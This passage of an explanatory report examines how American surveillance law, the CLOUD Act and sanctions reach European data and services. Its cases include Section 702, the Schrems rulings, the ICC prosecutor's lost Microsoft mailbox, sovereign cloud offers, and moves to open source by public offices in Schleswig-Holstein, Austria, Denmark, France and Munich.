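The court approves the rules but not each target. Agency analysts choose the targets by entering "selectors" such as email addresses, and must write down why they expect each one to yield foreign intelligence. They do not have to suspect the target of a crime. The approved topics are terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, drugs and "foreign governments and related entities". ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates American intelligence, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. According to the report, the law does not permit bulk collection, and the Department of Justice reviews every targeting decision by the NSA.

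Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under certifications that the court approved on 17 March 2026. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants the law reformed, points out that these certifications stay valid for a year even if the statute expires. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want Congress to restore Section 702 before the new members arrive in January 2027.

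The main dispute is over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that such a warrant would not help users abroad. Foreign customers of American firms would be affected much more if the law lapsed in March 2027. The government would then need a separate court order for each target, and would have to show that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. Few French manufacturers would fit that description, but a French ministry could, since FISA counts foreign governments as foreign powers. However, such orders apply to surveillance inside the United States, so storing a file in Ireland might begin to make a difference.

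### One ministry's file

Suppose a Danish ministry keeps a draft negotiating position on fishing rights in an American provider's Irish data centre. An American prosecutor who suspects that a company bribed one of the ministry's officials could get a warrant for that official's account. The provider would probably ask the prosecutor to go to the ministry instead, and would tell the ministry about the warrant unless a court forbade it. Microsoft promises to challenge any demand for foreign public-sector data. If Microsoft were the provider and lost its challenge, its staff would copy the draft from Ireland and hand it over.

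An intelligence analyst could get the official's messages more easily. A Danish negotiating position is information about a foreign government, so it fits an approved topic. The analyst enters the official's email address and gives a reason, and the provider has to supply the messages. No judge reviews the individual address, and according to Microsoft, the law forbids companies from ever disclosing a FISA order. The text of Section 702 doesn't limit it to data stored in the United States. Stephen Vladeck, an American law professor, concluded in a 2021 opinion for Germany's data protection authorities that it could reach data an American provider holds abroad.

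| How the ministry keeps the file | Criminal warrant | Section 702 directive |
|---|---|---|
| American provider, stored in Europe | Provider hands over a readable file unless a court accepts its objection | Provider probably has to hand over a readable file |
| The same, encrypted with keys the provider holds | No difference | No difference |
| The same, but only the ministry holds the keys | Provider can hand over only scrambled data and account records | The same |
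| Danish provider with no American business | Prosecutor has to ask Denmark for help | Cannot be used |

Encryption therefore helps only if the provider cannot undo it. Microsoft lets people who encrypt a Windows computer keep the recovery key themselves or store it in Microsoft's cloud. UC Today's *Microsoft Hands US Gov’t Encryption Keys* reports that the company gave American investigators keys stored in its cloud, apparently for the first time. Microsoft's promise never to give governments "our encryption keys" evidently doesn't cover keys that customers store with it. Many business cloud products also offer "customer-managed" keys, which the customer can replace or withdraw, but these are less safe than they sound because the provider's systems use them every day to open the files.

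If only the ministry holds the keys, the provider can store the draft but can't do much else with it. Searching documents, editing them in a browser and summarising them with an AI model all require the provider's computers to process readable text. In guidance completed in 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted encrypted backup as a safeguard but could not think of any technical measure that would protect data a foreign cloud provider has to process in readable form. The ministry would also lose its files if it lost the keys.

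Leaving American providers would not put the draft out of reach either. American agencies also intercept communications abroad under a presidential order, without any company's help and outside Section 702. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used its partnership with Denmark's military intelligence service to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway.

### Schrems I and II

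The EU's Court of Justice has never ruled on the CLOUD Act. Its two judgments about American surveillance concern companies' transfers of personal data from Europe to the United States, which EU law allows if the data will get an "adequate" level of protection there.

After the Snowden disclosures, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection commissioner that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to American servers. The commissioner rejected the complaint because the European Commission had found in 2000 that companies signed up to a set of principles called Safe Harbour gave adequate protection. An Irish court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down the Commission's decision in October 2015 in the judgment known as Schrems I. The court held that "adequate" means essentially equivalent to protection inside the EU.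 It also held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the core of the right to privacy, and that leaving people without any legal remedy violates the core of the right to judicial protection.

The Commission replaced Safe Harbour with the Privacy Shield in 2016, and the court struck that down in July 2020. In that ruling, Schrems II, the court examined Section 702 itself and found that it did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary. President Obama's directive of January 2014 did not solve this, because foreigners could not enforce it in court. The ombudsperson created under the Privacy Shield to handle complaints could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The judges let companies keep using standard contractual clauses, a template in which the recipient promises to protect the data. But before relying on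 them, an exporter now had to check whether the recipient's government could override the promises, and stop the transfer if it could not find a remedy.

Read strictly, this should have stopped a lot of business with American cloud firms, but enforcement was slow and patchy. In 2022 the Austrian and French regulators found that websites were breaking the rules by using Google Analytics, which measures their traffic. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner Meta €1.2bn and gave it about five months to stop its transfers. The Commission approved a third arrangement in July, before that deadline, so Meta never had to stop.

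### The Data Privacy Framework and Latombe's appeal

The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, depends on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order requires agencies to collect only what is necessary and proportionate. It also lets foreigners complain to an official in the intelligence director's office and then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court. The court is part of the executive branch, and complainants do not learn whether anyone spied on them or what the judges decided.

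The Commission had also counted on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five seats, to check that the intelligence services followed the executive order. On 27 January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few for the board to conduct formal business. The board still published a review in September 2025, and ODNI cites its finding that the agencies had updated their policies as required. Even if that finding is correct, the board is a weaker check than the one the Commission described, now that a president has removed three of its members. A future president could also revoke the executive order without Congress's approval.

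Philippe Latombe, the French MP who later chaired the Assemblée nationale's inquiry into digital dependence, asked the EU's General Court in 2023 to annul the Commission's decision. The court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. It found the review court independent enough, partly because the attorney general can dismiss its judges only for cause, and accepted that a review after the fact can make up for the lack of prior approval. It judged the decision on the facts of July 2023, so the later dismissals in Washington could not help Latombe's case. It left the Commission to decide whether to suspend the framework if American protections got worse.

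Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, according to *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale. In the notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, he asks the Court of Justice to annul the framework or send the case back. The Court might not rule on the framework itself, because the Commission argues that he has no right to sue. Schrems's challenges came through an Irish court, while Latombe went directly to the General Court, which requires applicants to show that the decision affects them individually. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains that the General Court skipped that question and ruled on the substance, but the Court of Justice could still consider it. The law firm Skadden (2025) reports that Schrems's organisation, noyb, is considering its own challenge, and advises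 companies to keep contractual clauses ready in case the framework is struck down.

### Microsoft before the French Senate

The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) scheduled a hearing of its inquiry into public procurement for 10 June 2025 with two Microsoft France executives, Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, the technical director for the public sector. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the senators asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, and added that this had never happened. heise online's *Not sovereign* specifies that the question was about data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the body that buys for French schools and town halls.

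This had been the law for seven years, though many reports treated it as a revelation. Microsoft can fight an American order in court and has to comply only if it loses, so ActuIA, a French news site about AI, overstated the law when it wrote that the company "cannot oppose" one. Carniaux's reassurance is hard to check because Microsoft would not have been free to say so if an intelligence agency had asked for the data under Section 702.

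The French Senate inquiry's summary, *Urgent Action Required to Avoid Going Off the Rails*, called the 2019 decision to put the Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud "a clear error". The health ministry had said that only Microsoft met its requirements, but documents given to the senators suggested that speed and cost mattered more. The ministry could buy Microsoft's service at once through UGAP, the public purchasing agency, while a French alternative would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The senators asked the government to move the platform to a provider beyond the reach of foreign law, and the hub chose Scaleway the following year.

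### How often American police get European organisations' data

Microsoft reports that in 2024 and 2025 it gave American law enforcement content belonging to 14 foreign organisations and stored outside the United States. It counted one such organisation in the first half of 2024, five in each of the next two half-years, and three in the second half of 2025. Only two of the 14 were in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland or Liechtenstein, although Microsoft's customers include much of Europe's government and industry. One of the two, a US government contractor in the EU, was counted in the first half of 2025, and the other in the second half.

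Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* puts disclosures of foreign organisations' data stored abroad to American law enforcement at 0.008% of all the demands the company receives. The percentage is so low partly because the total includes every police request worldwide, and nearly all of those concern private individuals' accounts. From July 2024 to December 2025, Microsoft disclosed organisations' content to American law enforcement 74 times, and roughly one in six of those cases involved a foreign customer's data stored abroad. Even so, the numbers are tiny, and an ordinary company's risk of having its data disclosed this way is negligible. Officials' private accounts are more exposed, as Microsoft received 115 American warrants for consumer content stored abroad in the second half of 2025.

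These counts leave out intelligence collection. In the first half of 2025, FISA orders for content covered between 33,500 and 33,999 Microsoft accounts. The law bars Microsoft from giving a more precise figure, and the company does not break the accounts down by country or type of customer. Nearly all of them must fall under Section 702, because American agencies had only 606 targets in all of 2025 under the parts of FISA that require individual court orders. Some of the accounts may belong to European ministries, but no provider's report can show whether any do.

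### What European governments can demand

American companies and officials often reply that European governments have similar powers, and they are largely right. In France the prime minister authorises intelligence surveillance without a judge's prior approval, after an independent commission gives its opinion. Germany's foreign intelligence service monitored foreigners abroad with so few limits that the constitutional court ordered a new law in 2020. Britain reportedly told Apple in early 2025 to provide access to users' encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption there.

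European police powers now also follow the principle behind the CLOUD Act. Since August 2026 an EU regulation has let prosecutors in any member state except Denmark order a provider that serves the EU to produce data, wherever it is stored. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A French provider with business abroad can be in the same position as Microsoft. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for customer data that the French company OVHcloud held on servers in France, Britain and Australia, although French law restricts such disclosures. A court in Ontario upheld the order in 2025.

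American and French laws on access to data are similar, but their effects differ more. France can demand files from Scaleway, but American government departments do not keep their files there, while much of the French state's work runs on Microsoft. A French ministry that moves to a French provider is subject only to its own government's powers, which it has no reason to fear. A French company that makes the same move replaces the American government's access to its data with the French government's, and may gain little unless it competes for contracts that interest Washington.

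## The International Criminal Court's email and the guarantees American providers then offered

A customer can still use a service after the provider has to hand over a file, but American law can also forbid the service itself. In 2025 this happened to the International Criminal Court (ICC) in the Netherlands, an American ally. The court, based in The Hague, tries people for genocide and war crimes. Most American allies belong to it, but the United States does not.

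### Who switched off the prosecutor's mailbox

In November 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister. On 6 February 2025 President Trump responded with an executive order that imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor. *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press report from May, explains that anyone who gives Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risks fines and prison. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

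Microsoft did not reply to Quell, but it has since given several accounts. In June its president, Brad Smith, said its measures had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. A spokesperson had earlier told the same outlet about a "process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in The New York Times that Microsoft said it had decided on the suspension in consultation with the court. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*, citing the trade publication DataNews, reports that Microsoft says the court itself moved Khan to Proton.

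Nobody disputes that Khan lost his Microsoft account because of the sanctions, or that the rest of the court kept its service. It is still unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators disabled the account, and whether Microsoft would have done it if the court had refused. The court has declined to comment. The spokesperson's word "excluding" and the word "disconnecting" in Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* both suggest that Microsoft took an active part.

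The story has grown as people have repeated it. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly said Khan's staff lost their email as well. In November 2026 an executive at T-Systems, which sells sovereign clouds and was formerly Microsoft's trustee in Germany, cited the court's temporary loss of access to Microsoft's services as a reason for European worry, according to 凤凰网's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

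### How sanctions reach a software company

In a sanctions listing, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds a name to a public list. Americans and American companies must then stop dealing with that person unless OFAC licenses an exception. Unlike with the warrants and directives described in the previous section, nobody serves an order on the provider. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info, gives the maximum criminal penalty as 20 years in prison and a $1m fine.

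No judge looks at the case first. A provider that wants to keep serving the customer can apply for a licence or sue the government. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the court, sued and won temporary protection in May 2025, but the ruling covered only him.

Foreign companies also face legal risk under the sanctions. *OFAC Publishes Regulations to Implement the Executive Order Imposing Sanctions*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that a non-American company can be liable for "causing" an American to violate them. OFAC can also add the foreign company to the sanctions list for giving "material support", which would cut it off from American banks and suppliers.

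Because such terms are vague, the sanctions are broader in practice than on paper. Zoé Paris, who works for a coalition of groups supporting the court, told Justice Info that people there ask daily what "material support" means. A supplier earns a few hundred dollars a year from a mailbox and could be prosecuted for a mistake, so the safe choice is to drop the customer even where the law doesn't require it, a practice lawyers call overcompliance.

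Microsoft looked for a way to avoid that choice. According to heise online, which cites the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche, its lawyers concluded that Microsoft only provides a technical platform and that customers decide which employees may use it. On that reading, the court was the customer and Khan was a user to whom it had given an account. Microsoft said it had taken no action against the accounts of four judges whom Washington sanctioned in June 2025. But the argument works only while the customer organisation itself is not on the sanctions list, and OFAC could reject it.

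In July 2025 Microsoft cut off a much larger customer, Nayara Energy, because of EU sanctions. Nayara is an Indian refiner 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Its staff lost their Outlook email and Teams a few days after the EU sanctioned it, although neither India nor the United States had done so and Nayara had paid for its licences. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service within about a week and said it was discussing continuity with the EU. Microsoft could not have used the platform argument here, because Nayara was the customer itself, whereas Khan was one user among hundreds at the ICC. An Indian company that buys from Microsoft therefore has some reason to fear European as well as American sanctions.

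Microsoft has also disabled services without a government order. In September 2025, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry during a review of allegations published in The Guardian.

### The court leaves, and Washington exempts its software

On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, a German package for email, documents and meetings. According to The Stack, openDesk combines at least nine open-source products and was first released in 2024. ZenDiS, which the German federal government owns, maintains it. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* puts the number of workstations affected at about 1,800. At list prices, that many Microsoft business subscriptions would cost roughly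 $1m a year, a negligible sum for a company with revenue above $280bn.

The court's evidence systems are harder to replace. Justice Info describes a five-year, $2.5m contract from 2022 with Relativity, a Chicago company whose cloud software stores and sorts evidence. Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture helped build the wider platform. An official at the court said over 90% of its work depended directly or indirectly on American companies in early 2025, according to the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), from a Dutch centre for international law.

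By September 2026 the court expected sanctions against the whole institution. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that Nazhat Shameem Khan, the deputy prosecutor, told the Financial Times that the court was building a "buffer". The court had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, found emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and paid staff months in advance.

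Buying from European suppliers did not always help the court. *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site CNews, reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions. If that is right, the court lost ProcoliX before the United States had put the court on its sanctions list.

On 9 October 2026 OFAC added the court to its sanctions list. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) also announced four general licences, which are exceptions open to anyone who meets their terms. According to Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), written by the law firm Steptoe, one permits telecommunications, cloud services and support for enterprise software, and another lets suppliers maintain or wind down their other dealings with the court until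 7 April 2027. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the software licence has no end date, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026).

The sanctions left the court's American software service legal, though people had expected them to end it. The State Department told de Volkskrant that exemptions are common where they suit American economic and security interests. According to a source quoted by Justice Info, some governments had also been warning Washington that sanctions on the whole court would hurt American companies. The administration probably did not want European buyers to see another case like Khan's, though it may also have wanted to keep a threat in reserve.

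In the Asser Institute explainer, the sanctions expert James Patrick Sexton points out that Washington can withdraw the licences at any time, and he thinks companies are already looking to drop the court. The EU could activate its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions. He doubts this would work, because most companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system.

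### What Microsoft promised in Brussels

Brad Smith made his best-known promises to Europe on 30 April 2025, after the United States sanctioned Khan but two weeks before the Associated Press reported the loss of Khan's email. The main promise, covered in Chan (2025), *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*, was that Microsoft would go to court against any order to halt its cloud operations in Europe and would put "business continuity arrangements" in place if it lost.

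Microsoft offered to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. It would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, and European partners would have a legal right to use them if necessary. A board of European nationals would oversee its data centres in Europe.

These promises address an order against Microsoft's whole European cloud, which Washington has never issued. They would have done little for Khan, because there was no order for Microsoft to contest. Microsoft could have challenged the sanctions, but it had promised only to fight orders to suspend its cloud.

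The plan for partners is also untested. A partner that took over the code would still need Microsoft's data centres and engineers who know how to run them. An order broad enough to shut down the cloud service might also forbid Microsoft's American staff to help the partner.

In June 2025 Microsoft followed its promises with products, including Sovereign Public Cloud. This runs in Microsoft's existing European data centres, so customers do not have to move. Staff in Europe approve and monitor any remote access by engineers elsewhere, and customers can keep their encryption keys on their own hardware. It is the least disruptive of the offers but also the weakest, because Microsoft still owns and runs everything and so could not give the guarantee that French senators asked Anton Carniaux for that month.

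Microsoft 365 Local lets customers who want more control run Microsoft's server software in their own buildings. They hold the data and the encryption keys, and an American order would not immediately stop their email. However, they need their own hardware and administrators, and they get an older calling product instead of Teams.

In a third version, partner companies operate Microsoft's cloud software for public bodies. Bleu, which belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, does this in France, and Delos Cloud, which belongs to the German software company SAP, does it in Germany. As with the German trustee cloud that Microsoft closed in 2021, Microsoft has no ready access to customers' files, but the partner now runs the whole service instead of controlling access to one run by Microsoft.

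### Amazon's German companies and Google's French partner

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its European Sovereign Cloud in October 2023 and opened it in January 2026, with data centres in the German state of Brandenburg and a planned investment of €7.8bn. Amazon owns the service through German companies set up for the purpose, and EU residents run it. Customers can keep their encryption keys outside Amazon's systems. Amazon also says it designed its servers so that its staff cannot log in to a customer's running machine. This protects customers better than a promise not to look, but Amazon writes the software that enforces the restriction and could in principle change it.

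AWS says a test it ran in October 2026 proved that the cloud can work without any infrastructure outside the EU, according to 凤凰网. The test is useful evidence about whether the cloud would keep working after a cut cable or a technical cut-off from the United States. It doesn't show what would happen if Washington ordered Amazon to stop the service, because the owner of a German limited company can normally give its managers binding instructions. The managers could refuse an instruction that broke German or EU law, and a court might then have to decide.

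Because the service is separate, with its own accounts, billing and logins, existing AWS customers have to set up again and move their applications across. It opened with around 90 services, fewer than half of Amazon's full range, and its list prices were somewhat higher than in the ordinary AWS region in Frankfurt.

Google lets another company, S3NS, run its cloud software in French data centres. Google agreed to create S3NS in 2021 with Thales, a French defence and electronics group, which controls the company. S3NS's own staff operate the software and inspect Google's updates before installing them. S3NS or the customer holds the encryption keys, and Google has no access to the data. In December 2025 France certified the service under SecNumCloud, its security standard for sensitive data, and S3NS has since won a part in a European Commission cloud contract.

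Customers get only some of Google's products, and new features arrive later because of the inspections. Fewer customers pay for the dedicated data centres and staff than pay for Google's worldwide cloud, which tends to raise the price. Temenos, a Swiss company that makes banking software, thinks Europe's sovereign clouds are still too immature for many large international banks, according to 凤凰网. Those banks need the same systems in several countries, a need that Microsoft's trustee cloud also failed to meet.

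| Offer | Owner | Who runs it | If Washington demands a file | If Washington orders a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft hands it over if it loses in court | Microsoft sues, then turns to European partners |
| Microsoft 365 Local | The customer owns the servers | The customer | Microsoft does not have it | Works for a time without updates |
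| Bleu and Delos Cloud | Orange and Capgemini; SAP | The same companies | Microsoft does not have it | Works for a time without updates |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon's German companies | Amazon probably has to hand over what it can read | Can run alone, but Amazon may tell it to stop |
| S3NS | Thales, with Google as junior partner | S3NS | Google does not have it | Works for a time without updates |

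The table leaves out the extra protection for files that customers get from holding the only keys.

Most of these offers are older than the dispute over Khan's email. Orange and Capgemini announced Bleu in 2021, the same year as Google's deal with Thales. French security rules, the Schrems II judgment and Snowden's disclosures had already created a market for them. The events of 2025 gave the sellers a better argument and pushed Microsoft to make promises about continuity of service as well as privacy.

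### Do the sovereign offers work?

*From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), a report from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, dismisses American sovereign clouds as "digital sovereignty washing". It argues that they resolve neither of Europe's main worries, the confidentiality of data and the continuity of service.

On confidentiality, the criticism is right about Microsoft's public cloud and probably right about Amazon's, since Amazon controls its German companies. It is much weaker for S3NS, Bleu and Delos. An American court can order Google to produce a file, but Google can't hand over a file it doesn't have. Thales, which owns S3NS, does a lot of business in the United States, so a prosecutor might try to reach S3NS through Thales, but that would be a harder case to make.

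Continuity is the bigger problem. If Google had to stop supplying S3NS, S3NS could no longer count on security fixes. Attackers would learn of flaws that its engineers might be unable to repair, and the service would become less safe every month. Customers would have valuable time to move to another supplier, but they would still have to move.

All the offers protect poorly against the kind of cut-off that has actually happened, in which Washington puts one named customer on its sanctions list. Microsoft or Amazon would need a licence or a favourable reading of the rules to keep serving that customer. A European operator such as S3NS or SAP would not break an American prohibition merely by serving a listed customer, but it could be put on the list itself, and Thales and SAP both have far more to lose in the United States than ProcoliX did. A sovereign cloud might not protect a French judge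 whom Washington had singled out, though it protects a French ministry reasonably well against a quarrel between Paris and Washington.

The providers reply that critics compare their products with a perfect alternative that nobody sells. AWS says it has not given the American government any business or government content stored outside the United States since it began reporting on this in 2020. Google says public buyers now ask about independent operation, control of keys and a way to move to another supplier, as well as where their data is stored. Its joint venture with Thales was designed to meet these demands. These are fair points about the past and about product design, but AWS's record covers only disclosures and is not evidence about an order to stop service.

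Clingendael proposes three alternatives. The most independent is open-source software that an organisation runs on its own premises. The second is a European provider that manages open-source software for customers, or that a government partly controls, so that the customer can leave if it needs to. The weakest is a European provider with closed software, which Clingendael calls "sovereignty for now" because it reduces dependence without ending it.

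The open-source licence for openDesk lets anyone copy and change the code, so no government can take it back, and German developers can keep updating it whatever Washington decides. But the United States could still sanction the people who run the software. The court may be safer with ZenDiS mainly because Washington would hesitate to put a company owned by the German government on a sanctions list.

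Both risks are smaller for most buyers than for a war crimes court. Christine Knackfuss-Nikolic, the chief sovereignty officer at T-Systems, told Reuters that a large company needs to move only the work that involves sensitive information. Her business depends on customers who worry about American providers, but she still expects them to leave much of their work with those providers.

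## European public offices that replaced American software, and those that kept it

Fear of American leverage is likely to affect public offices before companies, and several offices in Europe have replaced part of their American software since 2024. These changes are evidence about trust only if the offices feared what Washington might do, because an office that leaves Microsoft to save money would have left under any American president.

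### Schleswig-Holstein

Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, has gone furthest in replacing American software. In April 2024 its cabinet decided to replace Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, a free open-source package. In 2025 about 30,000 staff, including judges and police, moved from Microsoft's mail programs to the open-source Open-Xchange and Thunderbird in six months, according to heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein's e-mail systems converted to open source*. State government slides published by DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, count 41,500 mailboxes and about 2,000 incidents. That is about one incident for every 21 mailboxes, but an incident could be anything from a lost calendar entry to an outage at a court.

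heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports that almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax offices now use LibreOffice. The state expected to save more than €15m in licence fees in 2026, and a similar amount in later years, against one-off costs of €9m in 2026. It says the switch will pay for itself in under a year. That sum leaves out whatever the state spent before 2026 and the hours staff lost while they learned the new programs. Still, €15m is about €500 a year for each of the 30,000 staff, which is a lot to save on office software.

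Most of the state's computers still run Windows. The state wants to convert 60,000 computers, according to Niemeyer (2026) in *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig*. By September 2026, just over 200 people had moved to Linux, an open-source operating system, in the State Chancellery, which heise online (2026) describes as leading the way.

The switch has been unpopular with part of the staff. In September 2025 the state parliament debated who was to blame for the trouble with email (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2025), and the governing parties voted down a critical motion. Kianusch Stender, an opposition Social Democrat, told a local newspaper that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new programs. A year later, 49% of state employees rated the change positively, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). That seems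 a fairly good result for a compulsory change of software, though hardly an enthusiastic one.

In *Open Innovation and Open Source in Schleswig-Holstein*, Schrödter, the minister in charge, lists four risks of proprietary software: little power to shape the systems, little transparency, security risks and monopolistic pricing. The German computer magazine c't (2025) also names high licence costs as a reason for the state's decision. All of these concerns would apply equally to a German monopolist. The cabinet also made its decision nine months before Donald Trump returned to office. Schleswig-Holstein therefore seems to have acted mainly because of cost and lock-in, although the transatlantic quarrels of 2025 probably made the policy easier to defend.

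### Austria, Denmark and France

The Austrian armed forces moved 16,000 workstations from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice in 2025. They told heise online, in *Austria's armed forces switch to LibreOffice*, that they wanted to stay independent and process data only in-house. Mader's *Austrian Armed Forces replacing Microsoft Office with LibreOffice* reports that they consider LibreOffice cheaper but did not switch mainly to save money.

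Interoperable Europe's *Beyond the Switch* (2025), on a European Commission site, says the decision was made in 2021 and that the forces contributed improvements to LibreOffice. Soldiers who need a Microsoft program for their work can still apply for one. By then Microsoft was steering its Office customers towards the cloud, and an army has reason to refuse cloud software whichever country the provider comes from.

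Austria's economy ministry moved about 1,200 staff to Nextcloud, German open-source software for sharing files, on servers in Austria. The ministry cited data protection, after a risk assessment found foreign cloud services unsuitable for sensitive information. It had already begun to adopt Microsoft 365, a cloud office subscription, and it kept the subscription's calling program, Teams, for meetings with outsiders. Microsoft may therefore have lost little revenue from the ministry, although it holds less of the ministry's data.

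In June 2025 Denmark's digital ministry said it would replace Microsoft Office with LibreOffice. It planned to switch about half its staff first and finish by the end of the year if all went well. The minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, wrote that "we must never make ourselves so dependent on so few" as to lose freedom of action, according to Computing's *Denmark's Digital Ministry shifts from Microsoft to LibreOffice*.

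Early reports said the ministry would abandon Windows too, but Windows Central's *Denmark will stick with Windows* corrects this and quotes Olsen as rejecting "digital nationalism". Olsen also said the ministry could go back to Microsoft if the change proved too complicated. Her remarks were about a few dominant companies, but President Trump had been pressing Denmark for months to give up Greenland, and most Danes would have seen the connection. Copenhagen and Aarhus, the country's two largest cities, had already announced plans to leave Microsoft, citing tension with Washington as well as cost and Microsoft's dominance.

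France's switch involves the most people. In January 2026 the government announced that Visio, a video-calling program built by its own digital agency, would replace Teams, Zoom and other foreign tools across the state administration by 2027. After a pilot with 40,000 users, about 200,000 civil servants are to switch, according to heise online's *France replaces MS Teams and Zoom with its own video conferencing software*. ITdaily's *France switches to homemade Zoom alternative Visio* lists the defence ministry, the public health insurer and the national research centre CNRS among the first to switch completely.

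David Amiel, the minister responsible, complained that departments used too many different tools, and that this weakened data security and created strategic dependence, according to TechCentral.ie's *France replaces Teams, Zoom with local video system* (2026). Having too many tools is a routine administrative concern, but strategic dependence is about foreign suppliers, nearly all of them American. France's switch from Teams and Zoom to Visio is therefore better evidence of distrust than anything in Schleswig-Holstein.

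Ministers rarely accuse an ally in a press release, so their stated reasons may understate their fear. The dates of their decisions are further evidence of their motives. Schleswig-Holstein and the Austrian army decided before Trump's second term, while the Danish ministry and the French government announced their plans during it. But France had been developing its own tools for civil servants for years, and the Visio pilot had already run for a year. Distrust of Washington probably sped up projects that officials already wanted more often than it started new ones.

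### Munich's return to Windows

Munich's earlier switch shows that such a project can be undone. In 2003 Microsoft was ending support for Windows NT, which the city's offices used, and the city council voted to move to Linux instead of a newer Windows. It approved the detailed plan in 2004. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, interrupted a skiing holiday to argue against the switch. The council wanted to save money and avoid depending on one supplier's upgrade schedule, and American surveillance was not part of the debate.

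By 2013 nearly 15,000 computers ran the city's own version of Linux. The city said it had saved more than €10m compared with staying on Microsoft. A study Hewlett-Packard did for Microsoft reached the opposite conclusion. Neither the city nor Microsoft was neutral. Several thousand machines kept Windows because specialised programs needed it, so the city had to maintain two systems.

Dieter Reiter became mayor of Munich in 2014 and disliked the city's Linux system. In 2016, consultants from Accenture found that many of the problems came from how the city organised its IT departments, which changing the operating system would not fix. The council nevertheless voted in November 2017 to move every desktop computer to Windows, at a cost of about €50m. Critics pointed out that Microsoft had just moved its German headquarters into the city, but staff did have genuine complaints about the city's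 IT.

Munich's city council voted to return to Microsoft software four years after Edward Snowden's disclosures, when the PRISM surveillance program was public knowledge. In 2020 a new coalition in the city hall promised to prefer open source again. Neither change had an obvious link to events in Washington.

### Buyers who stayed, and spent more

Germany's federal government says it wants to depend less on suppliers outside Europe, but its spending on Microsoft licences rose 76% in two years. Thurrott's *The German federal government spends almost half a billion euros on Microsoft* gives the cost as €274.1m in 2023, €347.7m in 2024 and €481.4m in 2025.

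The Microsoft figure for 2025 is often described as the federal government's own bill, but it seems to cover other buyers too. In the Bundestag's *Zum Einkauf von IT-Gütern im Bereich des Bundes* (2026), the government puts its 2025 spending on software from all suppliers at €602.5m, made up of €247.5m for yearly licences, €115m for one-off purchases and €240m for maintenance. The licences and one-off purchases together come to €362.5m, which is less than the supposed Microsoft bill.

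This is probably because the Microsoft contract is also open to federal agencies outside the ministries and to organisations funded by federal grants. Another Bundestag paper gives lower figures for licences and services, €74m in 2017 and €204.5m in 2024, probably because it covers a narrower group of buyers. Spending rose steeply in both sets of figures.

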